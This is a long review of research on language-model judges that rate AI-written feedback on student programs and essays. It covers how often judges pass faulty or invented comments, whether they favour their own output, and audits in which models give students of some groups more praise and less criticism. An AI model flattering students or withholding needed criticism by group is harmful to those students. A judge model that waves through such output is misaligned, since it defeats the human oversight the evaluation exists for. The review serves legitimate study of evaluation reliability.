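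To check GPT-4's ratings, two people rated 80 comments without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. GPT-4 agreed with them 76% of the time, averaged over five criteria. However, the comments came from teachers and two older OpenAI models, Codex and GPT-3.5, so the check couldn't show whether GPT-4 overrated its own comments. Of the comments that the two people found encouraging, GPT-4 recognised only 28% as encouraging, so the teachers may well have been more encouraging than its ratings suggest.

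As Chen and colleagues describe it, a study of programming feedback by Koutcheme and colleagues (2024) also did not have people check GPT-4's ratings of its own comments, the ones it was most likely to overrate. GPT-4 rated 99% of its own comments as meeting all three of the study's criteria, compared with about 70% for GPT-3.5 and a small open model. The researchers found GPT-4's ratings too generous when they compared them with experts' ratings, but they made this comparison only for comments by GPT-3.5.

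A different judge isn't always better, though. Stahl, Nehring and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*, had the small model Mistral 7B write feedback on school essays, then had Mistral and Llama 2 rate how helpful it was. Twelve people rated 24 of the comments. Mistral's ratings of its own comments correlated at 0.61 with the human ratings of overall helpfulness, while Llama 2's showed almost no correlation, probably just because Llama 2 was a worse judge.

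With so few comments, the true correlation could be from about 0.3 to 0.8. A correlation also doesn't show whether a judge is too generous. If Mistral had rated every comment two points higher, the correlation would still have been 0.61.

One comment in this study shows why a judge of essay feedback needs to follow the student's argument. A student argued that libraries shouldn't remove books that offend people, and wrote about hating rap but understanding that many others enjoy it. The model called this an unrelated example and advised the student to avoid it. But the example arguably supports the student's point that one person's dislike is no reason to take something away from everyone else. A judge that also took the remark as a digression would give the advice full marks.

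### What each study leaves open

The differences between these studies matter more than their headline results, because each used a different combination of writers, judges and human raters.

| Study | Who wrote the feedback | Model judges | Human raters | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, programming | Nine teaching assistants and o1 | o1 | Three researchers, blinded | Whether o1 favours its own comments, all machine-written comments or its own reading of the rubric |
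| Chu and colleagues, essays | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and small trained models | Three teachers; one model wrote every comment | Whether the judges favour their own or other machine-written comments |
| Stahl and colleagues, stories | Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Gemini | Larger Gemma, Llama and Qwen models | Five people with writing or editing experience | Whether all the judges share a bias |
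| *Large Language Models as Evaluators in Education*, reading | GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o, two Llama models and two Gemma models | Five graduate students in AI | Whether GPT-4o and Llama overrate their own comments, and whether teachers would agree with the human raters |
| Wang and colleagues, literature reviews | Human assessors, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 | A model that extracts problems, checked against o1-mini | None for the quality of comments | Whether teachers would prefer the longer lists |
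| Scarlatos and colleagues, maths | Teachers and several models, including GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Two people, blinded, who saw none of GPT-4's comments | How much GPT-4 overrates its own comments |
| Stahl and colleagues, essays | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B and Llama 2 | Twelve people | Whether Mistral is too generous, and whether it would favour its comments over a teacher's |

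## Tests of whether judges notice faulty feedback

As the kappa example showed, a judge can agree with experts about most feedback and still pass most of the faulty comments. Measuring this requires a large set of comments in which experts have marked the faulty ones. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built such a set for programming feedback.

In one study, 14 language models commented on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Experts labelled every comment from six of the models, nearly 6,000 in all, and found about 7.5% invalid. Some of the invalid comments suggested a wrong fix, and others referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. All 14 models then judged the comments. Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

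For a judge exactly at those two limits, 1,000 comments would look like this:

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound | 888 | 37 | 925 |
| Faulty | 56 | 19 | 75 |
| Total | 944 | 56 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 90.7% of the 1,000 comments, but it approves 75% of the faulty ones. A program that approved every comment would agree with the experts 92.5% of the time. Kappa is a better measure here because it corrects for chance agreement, and it is only about 0.24. Two-thirds of the comments the judge rejects are sound, so its rejections aren't reliable either.

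Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the faulty comments, the highest share of the 14 judges, but it passed only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share. On the same 1,000 comments, it would catch 40 of the 75 faulty ones and reject 150 valid ones, so its agreement with the experts would be about 82% and its kappa 0.22. A developer who chose between the two judges by agreement, or even by kappa, would pick the one that catches half as many faults.

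The prompt may have made the judges less critical of the feedback. It attributed the comments to a teaching assistant and asked the judges to compare the student's program with the assistant's corrected version, which the generator had actually written. But it also warned them that the feedback might be invalid.

### The effect on a generator's score

A high false approval rate inflates scores and also makes generators look more alike. Experts labeled 86.5% of GPT-4's comments and 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's as valid, a difference of 8.9 points. The judge in the table passes 96% of sound comments and 75% of faulty ones, so it would pass 93.2% of GPT-4's comments and 95.0% of Claude 3 Opus's. With this judge, each point of real difference between two generators adds only 0.21 points to the difference in their scores.

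Judges in the study mostly overestimated quality, but the largest single error was an underestimate. One judge put the share of valid comments from Alibaba's Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2%, when the true share was 92.8%.

These results make it hard to interpret the figures in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), in which GPT-4.1 judged 442 comments and labelled 92.5% helpful and only 2.0% (nine comments) incorrect. If GPT-4.1 caught a quarter of the incorrect comments and raised no false alarms, the real number would be 36, or about 8%. In the same study, a model also wrote test cases to show students where their programs failed, and a computer could check these. Of the test cases, 24% were wrong, because the correct solution failed them, and another 10% exposed no failure. Writing a test case is a different task from explaining a bug, so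 the comments could still have been much better than the tests.

### Majority votes and vetoes

In the study by Jain and colleagues, a majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. A comment passed the vote if at least eight judges passed it. When most judges miss most faults, the majority usually passes a faulty comment.

The researchers therefore tried a "minority veto", which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. This raised the share of invalid comments caught to 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones. The veto was also less affected by missing verdicts, which it ignores. Judges failed to return a usable verdict 9.7% of the time, and the majority rule in effect counted each missing verdict as a rejection. The majority rule's largest error in estimating a generator's quality was 14.8 points, which fell to 4.8 after the researchers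 repaired most of the broken output. The veto's largest error after the repairs was 2.8 points.

The veto estimates average quality well, but it would still let more than two-thirds of the faulty comments reach students. In 1,000 comments, it would pass about 52 of the 75 faulty ones and reject 42 sound ones. These errors nearly cancel, so the reported quality is 93.5% when the true figure is 92.5%. The researchers also needed expert labels to find that four was the best number. They could use the same labels to correct the judges' estimates statistically, which cut the largest error to 1.2 points.

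All 14 judges passed the same 26% of the invalid comments (the paper also gives the figure as 29%), so no voting rule could have caught them. If each judge had independently caught a quarter of the invalid comments, about 2% would have been missed by all 14. If each had caught 15%, the figure would have been about 10%.

A veto also produces a larger share of false alarms as faults become rare. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), the education company MagicSchool describes the opposite problem from the one in the programming study. Real failures had become rare, so most of what its judges flagged was a false alarm, and the company adjusted all 21 judges to flag less. If one output in 1,000 is seriously faulty and a judge wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, staff get about ten false alarms for every real failure. MagicSchool's panels stop as soon as one judge passes an output, so they raise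 an alarm only when every judge rejects it. This makes sense for a team that can't read hundreds of alerts, but one judge that shares the generator's mistake is enough to let a faulty output through. The company partly guards against this by testing its judges on a set of severe failures that they should always catch.

### Earlier results with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

Researchers had noticed the favourable bias before anyone measured it on this scale. *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback* (Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues, 2024), the study of GPT-4's ratings mentioned earlier, used 150 comments that GPT-3.5 had written for students in an online programming course. An experienced teacher had already rated the comments, and GPT-4 rated them again on three yes-or-no criteria.

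| Criterion | Comments that failed, according to the teacher | Kappa between GPT-4 and the teacher |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mentions every real problem | 68 | 0.48 |
| Mentions at least one real problem | 23 | 0.22 |
| Mentions no invented problems | 72 | 0.40 |

The published figures imply that GPT-4 passed about half of the comments that missed a problem and about half of those that invented one. On the middle criterion, it seems to have passed nearly all of the 23 failures, though the paper's counts for that row don't quite add up. The researchers called GPT-4 "quite reliable" but advised against using it to decide whether to send a particular comment to a student, which seems right given how many faulty comments it passed.

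In the same year, Jia, Cui and colleagues looked for invented content in feedback on graduate students' software project reports (*On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments*). This is closer to essay feedback because the reports were prose of about 700 words. Two people checked each sentence of the feedback against the report. They found invented or unsupported content in 23.5% of the sentences by GPT-4 and 27.1% of those by BART, a small older model that the researchers had trained on an instructor's comments. One piece of feedback recommended adding a table of contents to a report that already had one.

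Jia and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 to find the invented sentences in a larger set of BART's feedback, where 29% of sentences were invented. It got an F1 of 0.49, which rose to 0.57 after training on human labels. Flagging every sentence as invented would have scored 0.45, so without that training GPT-3.5 could barely tell which sentences were invented. Some sentences counted as invented were true. One comment said that the code should have been shown in a larger font. The font was small, but the text given to the model didn't mention font size.

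### Lenient judges and shared errors

None of these results shows that a judge shares the generator's errors, because a merely lenient judge also passes most faults. Telling the two apart requires knowing which faults the judge passes. Suppose a set contains 100 faults typical of the generator and 100 that it rarely makes. A judge that passes 75 of each is lenient. A judge that passes 95 of the typical faults and 55 of the others has the same false approval rate of 75%, but it misses more of the generator's typical faults, which suggests shared errors.

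There is good reason to expect clustering, because model-written feedback often reports problems that don't exist, and a judge that would make the same mistakes is unlikely to flag them. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Estévez-Ayres and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 looked for three kinds of error in student programs and often reported errors that weren't there. Models that report too many errors in students' work may therefore overlook false errors in feedback on it. Koutcheme and colleagues suspected something like this when GPT-4 approved nearly all of its own comments, but nobody had labelled those comments.

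Their follow-up study, *Evaluating Language Models for Generating and Judging Programming Feedback* (Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues, 2024), comes closest to a test. Eight models commented on 57 incorrect Python programs. Experts rated all 456 comments, and seven of the models judged them too. Each judge first wrote its own diagnosis of the bug and then rated the comment. In a second round, the researchers gave it the true bug instead. If the judges were only lenient, the true bug should have improved their ratings about equally, whichever model wrote the comment. The table shows the gain in the judges' score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises wrongly passed comments most heavily.

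| Judge | Gain on other models' comments | Gain on its own comments |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Phi-3 mini | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Four of the seven judges gained clearly more on their own comments, which is what shared errors would produce. But the study's design may have caused much of this difference. Each judge wrote its diagnosis from the same prompt it had used to write the comment, with randomness turned off, so the two texts should have been almost identical. When GPT-4o judged its own comment, it was in effect comparing the comment with a copy. Developers are often advised to have the judge solve the task first, which could create the same problem if the judge and the generator are the same model.

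Each judge also had only 57 comments of its own, and the score depends on how many of the comments were good. A three-model jury did no better than its members, with a kappa of 0.06 before it received the true bugs and 0.26 afterwards.

The o1 ratings of programming feedback discussed earlier also hint at a shared error. Chen and colleagues found that o1 overrated how well its own comments identified the student's mistake, but they don't report that it did so for the teaching assistants' comments. o1 may instead simply prefer its own comments.

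No published study of feedback clearly shows that judges are more likely to miss the kinds of fault they make themselves. The larger programming study offers a hint of this, because all 14 judges passed some faulty comments and the judges included the models that wrote them. But those faults may just have been hard to spot. Jain and colleagues assumed that each judge catches the same share of faults whichever model made them, and acknowledged that this may be false. Their data are public, and all six labelled generators also served as judges, so other researchers could check whether each model misses its own faults more often than the other judges miss them.

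### Newer models and comments on essays

Progress since GPT-4 has been uneven. In the 2025 study, whose judges included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, later models didn't reliably give better estimates than earlier ones. Nobody appears to have measured how often the strongest models of late 2026 wrongly approve student feedback, and they may well do better.

The most recent evidence on essays comes from *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models' comments are less varied than teachers'. The researchers first used three small judges (GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) to remove unacceptable comments. The researchers then examined a sample of the cases in which the judges disagreed, and found that judges had accepted comments that misdiagnosed a problem or called something missing when it was elsewhere in the essay.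 Judges had also rejected sound comments by teachers, such as "comma after to" and some that pointed out a contradiction between distant parts of the essay.

In the final results, 100.0% of the comments by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash counted as accurate, compared with 88.6% of the teachers'. This is weak evidence of the models' accuracy. The researchers kept every unanimous verdict, so a false comment that all three judges passed still counted as accurate, and two of the judges came from the same developers as these two models. Where the judges split, Claude Sonnet 5 decided, and it sided with the lone objector in 36.4% of the cases where two judges had passed a comment. People who checked 5,000 of its decisions to overrule the majority agreed with 96% of them. A single objection therefore seems to be a good reason to recheck an essay comment, but such objections are wrong too often to justify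 rejecting the comment automatically.

The programming results about false statements on the student's work are the most likely to carry over to essays. A comment that asks for evidence the essay already contains is much like one that reports a bug the program doesn't have. But an essay has no test suite, and no single known bug that someone could describe to the judge.

Priority carries over much less well, and even the programming studies treat it differently from one another. Jain and colleagues counted a comment as valid even if it suggested a general improvement to the code or gave an unnecessary explanation. About one in six of their valid comments did one of these things. Koutcheme and colleagues marked comments down for irrelevant suggestions, and only 39% of GPT-4o's comments met all of their criteria. A judge's false approval rate depends heavily on which definition of a valid comment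 the experts use.

The choice of what to comment on matters even more for essays. One student in the collection used by Tan and colleagues wrote to a principal in favour of banning phones at school, then argued that letting students use them at lunch was an excellent idea. The student also wrote "hear" instead of "here". A comment that corrects the spelling is accurate and would improve the letter, so it meets all three of the judges' criteria, but a teacher would probably want the student to first decide which policy the letter supports. In all, 73% of the models' comments were about mechanical fixes, compared with 48% of the teachers'.

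The specialised essay judges built by Chu and colleagues don't fill this gap. Their validity judge is given only the rubric's description of the essay's score, not the essay itself. It could approve a complaint about weak organisation because the essay scored low for organisation, even if the complaint named the wrong paragraph. The teachers were choosing between two comments, so they had to pick one even if both were false or missed the main problem.

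## Audits of bias toward groups of students

A model can give one group of students worse feedback than another without writing anything false. Suppose two students from different groups hand in the same essay, and the model tells one to find stronger evidence and the other that the story is powerful. Both comments may be accurate and polite, so a judge model that checks for errors would pass both. Researchers have tested models that write feedback and models that score essays for this kind of unequal treatment, but almost always separately.

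### One essay, several descriptions of the student

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) is the most detailed audit of essay feedback. It covers 600 persuasive essays by eighth-grade students, half about compulsory community service and half about a landform on Mars that looks like a face. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, all now superseded, commented on every essay in the role of a middle school English teacher. The researchers then repeated the request with the same essays and one added sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American".

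To find out what the sentence changed, they compared how often each word appeared in the two sets of feedback:

log-odds ratio = ln(odds of the word in one set / odds of the word in the other)

z = log-odds ratio / its standard error

Suppose "evidence" appears 200 times in 100,000 words of feedback for students described as Black and 300 times in the same amount for students described as White. The log-odds ratio is about −0.41 and z is about −4.5. The researchers counted a word as distinctive if it appeared at least 30 times and z was above 1.96 or below −1.96. They also smoothed the counts so that rare words would not produce extreme values. The table lists some of the distinctive words.

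| Description | Compared with | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | great, powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| English language learner | No description | spelling, verb, tense, vocabulary | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Learning disability | No description | great, try, easier, shorter | reasoning, analysis, vague |
| Female | Male | love, wonderful, empathy, we | explain, claim, data, contradict |
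| Unmotivated | Motivated | let's, great, love, interesting | structure, clarity, nuanced |

Tan and colleagues conclude that students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or having a learning disability got more praise and less constructive criticism. English learners got plenty of correction, mostly about grammar and spelling, at the expense of comments on their arguments. Students described as low achievers got blunt corrections, while high achievers got suggestions for developing their ideas.

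The researchers found similar themes in all four models when they analysed each one separately. The word lists alone aren't evidence of this, because the researchers kept only words that were distinctive for more than one model. The four models came from only two developers. The lists for race and gender depended heavily on the assignment, with only 24 to 38% of the top words appearing for both essay topics.

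The researchers also measured how much of the feedback consisted of each group's 20 most distinctive words. The share rose from 4.9% to 8.7% for English learners and from 1.0% to 2.9% for Black students. Some increase was guaranteed because the researchers chose words that were more common in that same feedback. Describing the student as White also raised the share of words typical of feedback for Black students, but only by about 0.4 percentage points. Any mention of race therefore seems to have some effect.

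When the researchers gave the models only a name, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily, the effects were smaller and less consistent. A product that gives the model only students' names may therefore have less of this problem than one that draws on school records, which can include language status, disability and past grades.

Some of these differences could be good teaching. The prompt asked for feedback that would best address the student's needs, and an English learner may well want help with verb tenses. But models also gave more English corrections when the student was described as Hispanic. That description doesn't indicate how well a student writes English, and the models could judge that from the essay, which was the same each time. The researchers counted words and did not have teachers rate the feedback, so we can't tell from the audit how often a comment left out the criticism a student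 most needed.

### Gender in the essay and in the prompt

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) tested some newer models and a subtler cue in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, a gender audit first released in November 2025. They took 600 school essays that mentioned men or women, changed male words to female ones (such as "he" to "she") in 300 of them, and did the reverse in the other 300. In a second experiment, they left the essays unchanged and told the model that the author was John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school.

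They converted each piece of feedback into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then tested whether the two sets of feedback were further apart than they would be with randomly shuffled labels. The table gives the effect sizes as Cohen's d, where 0.2 is usually called small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Model | Male words made female | Female words made male | John compared with Emily |
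|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 0.02 | 1.19 |

All six models responded when male words were replaced with female ones, but none responded clearly to the reverse. A second measure of distance gave slightly larger effects, up to 0.35, for the male-to-female change. Only three models responded to the stated gender of the author.

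A larger distance means that the feedback changed, not that it got worse. One student wrote about an article on the Seagoing Cowboys, and after the swap GPT-4o mini praised the student's passion for the "Seagoing Cowgirls". Repeating a swapped word increases the distance without any bias. This repetition probably isn't the whole explanation, because it should have affected the reverse swap too. The difference between the two swaps remains unexplained.

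The result for John and Emily has a similar problem, because some of the effect may come from changing the name and school at all, whichever ones are used. GPT-4o mini's feedback for Alex differed from John's by 0.56 and from Emily's by 0.68, about as much as John's and Emily's differed from each other.

Du and colleagues also read samples of the feedback and found that the comments for Emily were warmer and more personal but more directive, such as "Avoid overly complex sentences", while John got more optional suggestions. However, the measured amount of language that supports a student's independence differed little between John (28) and Emily (27.1), and was lowest for Alex (25.5). The evidence for more directive feedback to girls is therefore weak. The evidence for a warmer tone is more convincing, since *Marked Pedagogies* found it too, with a different method and mostly different models.

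### Severity and halo in model raters

Two ideas from research on human raters, severity and halo, are useful for checking a judge. Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower scores than others do for the same work. Halo is the tendency to let an overall impression influence every separate score, so an essay with a strong argument also gets undeserved credit for grammar.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit released in August, had 12 models from four developers score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 essays in English. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Yet all 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, so the correlations did not show how harsh each model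 was.

On the English essays, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 15 to 33% of the scale, while two trained raters differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but on a fairer measure the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters.

A severe judge may be equally harsh on everyone, so severity alone doesn't show bias against a group. Sunkavalli tested whether severity differed between strong and weak essays and between the two collections, but not between groups of students. Neither collection records who the students were. On two of the four English assignments, judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. On another there was no such pattern, and on the fourth they were harsher on weak essays. Any effect on a group that writes more of the weak essays would therefore depend on the assignment.

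It is still unclear whether judges show more halo than trained raters. The planned comparison suggested that they show at least as much, but it compared judges on Brazilian essays with people on English ones. When both scored the same English essays, the typical judge showed less halo than either human rater. Asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved the judges' halo, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. Nobody seems to have measured halo in judges of feedback, where it could help an overly flattering comment pass, because a high score for warm tone may also raise the comment's score for useful next steps.

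Sunkavalli registered the study's predictions before collecting the data and highlights two that failed. The first was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. Some judges swapped places, but the largest swap involved a difference of only 0.029 in kappa, below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The second was that new versions of a model would show "silent drift", becoming harsher or more lenient while their agreement with people stayed the same. Severity shifted in all five updates tested, by as much as 133 points, but agreement clearly changed in four of them. Developers could therefore have noticed most of the updates by checking agreement with human scores.

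### Grammar, argument and non-native English

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, April 2026) shows where this severity is concentrated. The audit used five open models to score three collections of essays. The table shows the average error of the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, on the two collections with separate scores for each trait. The scale runs from 1 to 5, and the prompt named the traits without describing them.

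| Collection | Trait | Average error |
|---|---|---:|
| ELLIPSE | Grammar | −1.04 |
| ELLIPSE | Conventions, such as spelling and punctuation | −1.05 |
| ELLIPSE | Cohesion | −0.12 |
| DREsS | Language | −0.50 |
| DREsS | Organisation | −0.24 |
| DREsS | Content | +0.18 |

The model was much harsher on grammar than on cohesion or content. Giving it the full rubric narrowed the gap on ELLIPSE, mainly by making the model harsher on cohesion. For this model, five essays with human scores were enough to detect the bias on grammar. Detecting a bias on content took 95 or more, and in one case about 6,500 weren't enough. A developer with a small sample could therefore correct the grammar scores without learning whether the content scores were biased.

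As described earlier, other judges also scored the ELLIPSE essays too low. But all the writers are English learners, so neither result shows that models are harsher on learners than on native speakers who make the same mistakes. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the models may apply a native speaker's standard because the prompts said nothing about the writers. Telling a judge that the writer is learning English might fix this, but *Marked Pedagogies* suggests that the same information could lower its expectations of the argument.

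Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of style more directly. They wrote 20 short essays, then rewrote each one in non-native phrasing, in slang and with grammar mistakes, keeping the content the same. They told two models to ignore style. On average, Llama 3.3 70B still took off 1.35 points out of 10 for non-native phrasing and 1.90 for slang, and Qwen 2.5 72B took off 0.90 and 1.20. The penalties were much smaller in mathematics and programming. The sample is small. Slang arguably makes a formal essay less persuasive, so the penalty for non-native phrasing is more worrying.

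The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a study by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored the same piece of writing differently when the student's stated race, class or type of school changed.

### Would a judge notice?

These audits make a shared bias plausible. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the models that concentrated on grammar in feedback for English learners, and it also marked down non-native phrasing when told not to. As a judge, it might well approve of feedback that discusses only a learner's grammar. But none of these audits asked a judge to rate the feedback, and no published study appears to have tested whether a judge would approve biased feedback on an essay.

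The closest study, *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), covers tutoring in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It had five models tutor the same simulated student, and changed only what the tutor was told about the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income. GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, then scored each of the tutor's messages on criteria such as whether the tutor recognised a mistake. This judge was instructed to ignore the student's background.

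The researchers found gaps when they compared scores for the same question under different descriptions of the student. The largest gaps were in physics, for first language and immigration. For a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, the average effect of first language was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no consistent difference and 1 means that one description always scored higher. These averages ignore the direction of each gap, but they show that pairing a judge's ordinary scores afterwards can reveal unequal treatment, even though the judge was never asked to look for it.

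An audit that uses a rubric works only if the rubric measures what went wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' rubric, a correction softened with praise or hedging gets a 1 for tone, and a blunt one gets a 0. A tutor that softened every correction for immigrant students would get higher tone scores for those students, whether or not it made their mistakes clear. The judge agreed well with three researchers on 180 messages, but Zhao and colleagues don't report whether it was equally accurate for every group.

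Judge models also have trouble recognising excessive praise. In *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), people labelled whether the praise in responses by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was excessive. Given one excessive response and one acceptable one, GPT-5.4 as the judge scored the excessive one as worse about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A measure designed for the task did so 92% of the time. Against the labels of two teachers with more than 30 years' experience each, the judge was right 70% of the time and the measure 84%. Adding up the praise in a response also beat the judge, with 76%.

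Excessive praise was most common where answers were open to interpretation, though the responses studied were not essay feedback. People found it in about half of GPT-5.4's responses on moral questions and in less than 3% of those on mathematics, chemistry and economics.

The better measure allows more praise when work exceeds what one would expect from that person, which is sensible when a five-year-old solves a sum. But if a judge expects less from an English learner, the measure would also allow the extra praise that *Marked Pedagogies* found.

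*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) examines how typos and other surface noise can distort a judge's rating of the bias in a text. This is a risk when a judge is asked directly whether a comment on a student essay is biased, because such comments often quote misspelled sentences.

### Why single ratings can hide the bias

A teacher who reads one comment can't see what the same model would have written for a different student. In a similar case, Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for children, found that AI tools for writing behaviour plans recommended more punitive measures for students with names associated with Black Americans (Chalkbeat, *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*, 2025). Education Week (2025) noted that some of the problems the report identified were easy for teachers to miss.

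A judge that rates one comment at a time can also miss differences in how the generator treats groups of students. Suppose 100 essays all lack evidence, and the generator points this out in 80 of its comments when it knows nothing about the students, but in only 50 when it is told that they are English learners. The other comments correct spelling or praise the opening, accurately and politely. If the judge checks accuracy and tone, it might pass 95% of the comments in both sets.

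The developer would see an average of 95%, both overall and for each group after splitting the scores by description. Yet 30 of the students lost the criticism they most needed because of how the prompt described them. If the judge also scores praise more highly, the English learners' feedback could even score higher.

A judge could detect the omission by reading a single comment if it first worked out what the essay most needed. But models and teachers seem to differ most on that part of the task.

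### A paired test

A more direct test would give a judge two comments on the same essay, written under different descriptions of the student, and check whether it penalises the one that holds back criticism. It could work like this:

1. Teachers choose essays with one clear main problem, such as a claim with no evidence.
2. One model comments on each essay several times, with and without a description such as "English language learner".
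3. Teachers who can't see the descriptions mark which comments raise the main problem.
4. The researchers form pairs in which only the comment written without the description raises it, and remove names or other clues to the student's identity.
5. The judge scores each comment separately, then sees both and chooses the more useful one, with the order swapped the second time.

The main result would be the penalty for leaving the problem out:

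penalty = (average score when the comment raises the problem) − (average score when it does not)

Here are some invented scores from 1 to 5:

| Rater | Raises the problem | Leaves it out | Penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Teachers | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Judge, no description | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Judge, told that the student is an English learner | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.1 |

This judge penalizes withheld criticism only about a quarter as much as the teachers do, so it would let most of it pass. The penalty shrinks further when the judge is told that the student is learning English, which would suggest that it shares the generator's lower expectations of these students.

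The penalty is the difference between two scores from the same judge, so a judge that is equally severe on both comments gets the same result as a lenient one. A judge's preference for its own writing should mostly cancel out too, because the same model wrote both comments. Running the test with judges from several developers would show how widely the judges share the standard.

Asking a judge to choose between two comments tests something different from asking it to score each one separately. A judge might pick the more critical comment 90% of the time when it sees both, yet give the two almost the same score when it sees them separately. Such a judge would be useful for audits of paired comments, but it wouldn't protect students from biased feedback if a developer used it to approve comments one by one.

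The two comments may also differ in length or warmth. To check for this, the researchers could take a comment that raises the problem and replace only the sentence that raises it with praise of the same length. They should also compare pairs of comments written under the same description, because models vary from one attempt to the next.

The teachers should make their first ratings without seeing the descriptions, because they may have the same bias. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially White teachers, gave minority students more praise and less criticism. If the teachers and the judge both excused a missing criticism because of this bias, their agreement would make the judge look accurate. A second group of teachers could then see the descriptions and decide whether any differences were reasonable, for example because a student had asked for help with verb tenses.

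## Expert ratings and student results as outside standards

To find out whether a judge shares its generator's biases, a school has to compare the judge's ratings with something that didn't come from a language model. It can ask experienced teachers to rate the same feedback, or look at what students do after reading it. Both standards are imperfect, because teachers often disagree about feedback and students can improve an essay without learning anything they could use in the next one.

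### How far teachers agree

*How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study to compare expert ratings with student results. It covers 20,255 essay drafts by 1,899 university students in a compulsory online course for English learners. GPT-4o corrected the drafts, and three systems turned the corrections into comments. Two used GPT-4o to write the comments, and the third filled in fixed templates. All the comments were about language errors, not arguments or evidence.

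Four teachers with at least nine years' experience each rated 581 of the comments. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa.

| What the teachers rated | Alpha |
|---|---:|
| Whether the correction was valid | 0.70 |
| Whether the comment was factually correct | 0.65 |
| Whether it explained what was wrong and why | 0.61 |
| Overall quality | 0.45 |
| Whether it was relevant to the error | 0.30 |
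| Whether the student could understand it | 0.04 |
| Whether it said what to do | −0.004 |

The lowest figure is misleading, because the teachers thought that nearly every comment said what to do, and a few scattered objections were enough to bring alpha down to zero. Alpha for understanding depended on the student's level. It was 0.39 for the strongest of the three main groups of students, 0.17 for the middle group and −0.18 for the weakest. Teachers seem to find it hard to agree on what a weak student will understand, so they are a more reliable standard for accuracy than for whether a comment suits its reader.

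Agreement among raters also depends on how easy the cases are. In *Beyond Scores* (2024), five information technology teachers rated machine-written feedback on short answers. Their agreement on the feedback's accuracy (alpha) was 0.77 when the student had left the answer blank, but 0.19 when the student had written something.

High agreement between raters doesn't prove that they are experts. The two people who checked the essay feedback in Jin and colleagues' study made the same choice in 85.3% of 136 pairs before discussing them. Both were algorithm engineers, not teachers, and people with similar training can agree closely without knowing what would help a teenager revise.

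### Noise and real disagreement

Low agreement can mean that raters were unsure or careless, or that they have different views about teaching. *Which Feedback Is More Effective?* (Cavalcanti, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to distinguish these explanations. In the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash commented on five skills in each of 30 Brazilian practice exam essays, using three prompts. One prompt asked for plain corrections, another followed Hattie and Timperley's three questions, and the third followed Nicol and Macfarlane-Dick's principles, which encourage students to assess their own work.

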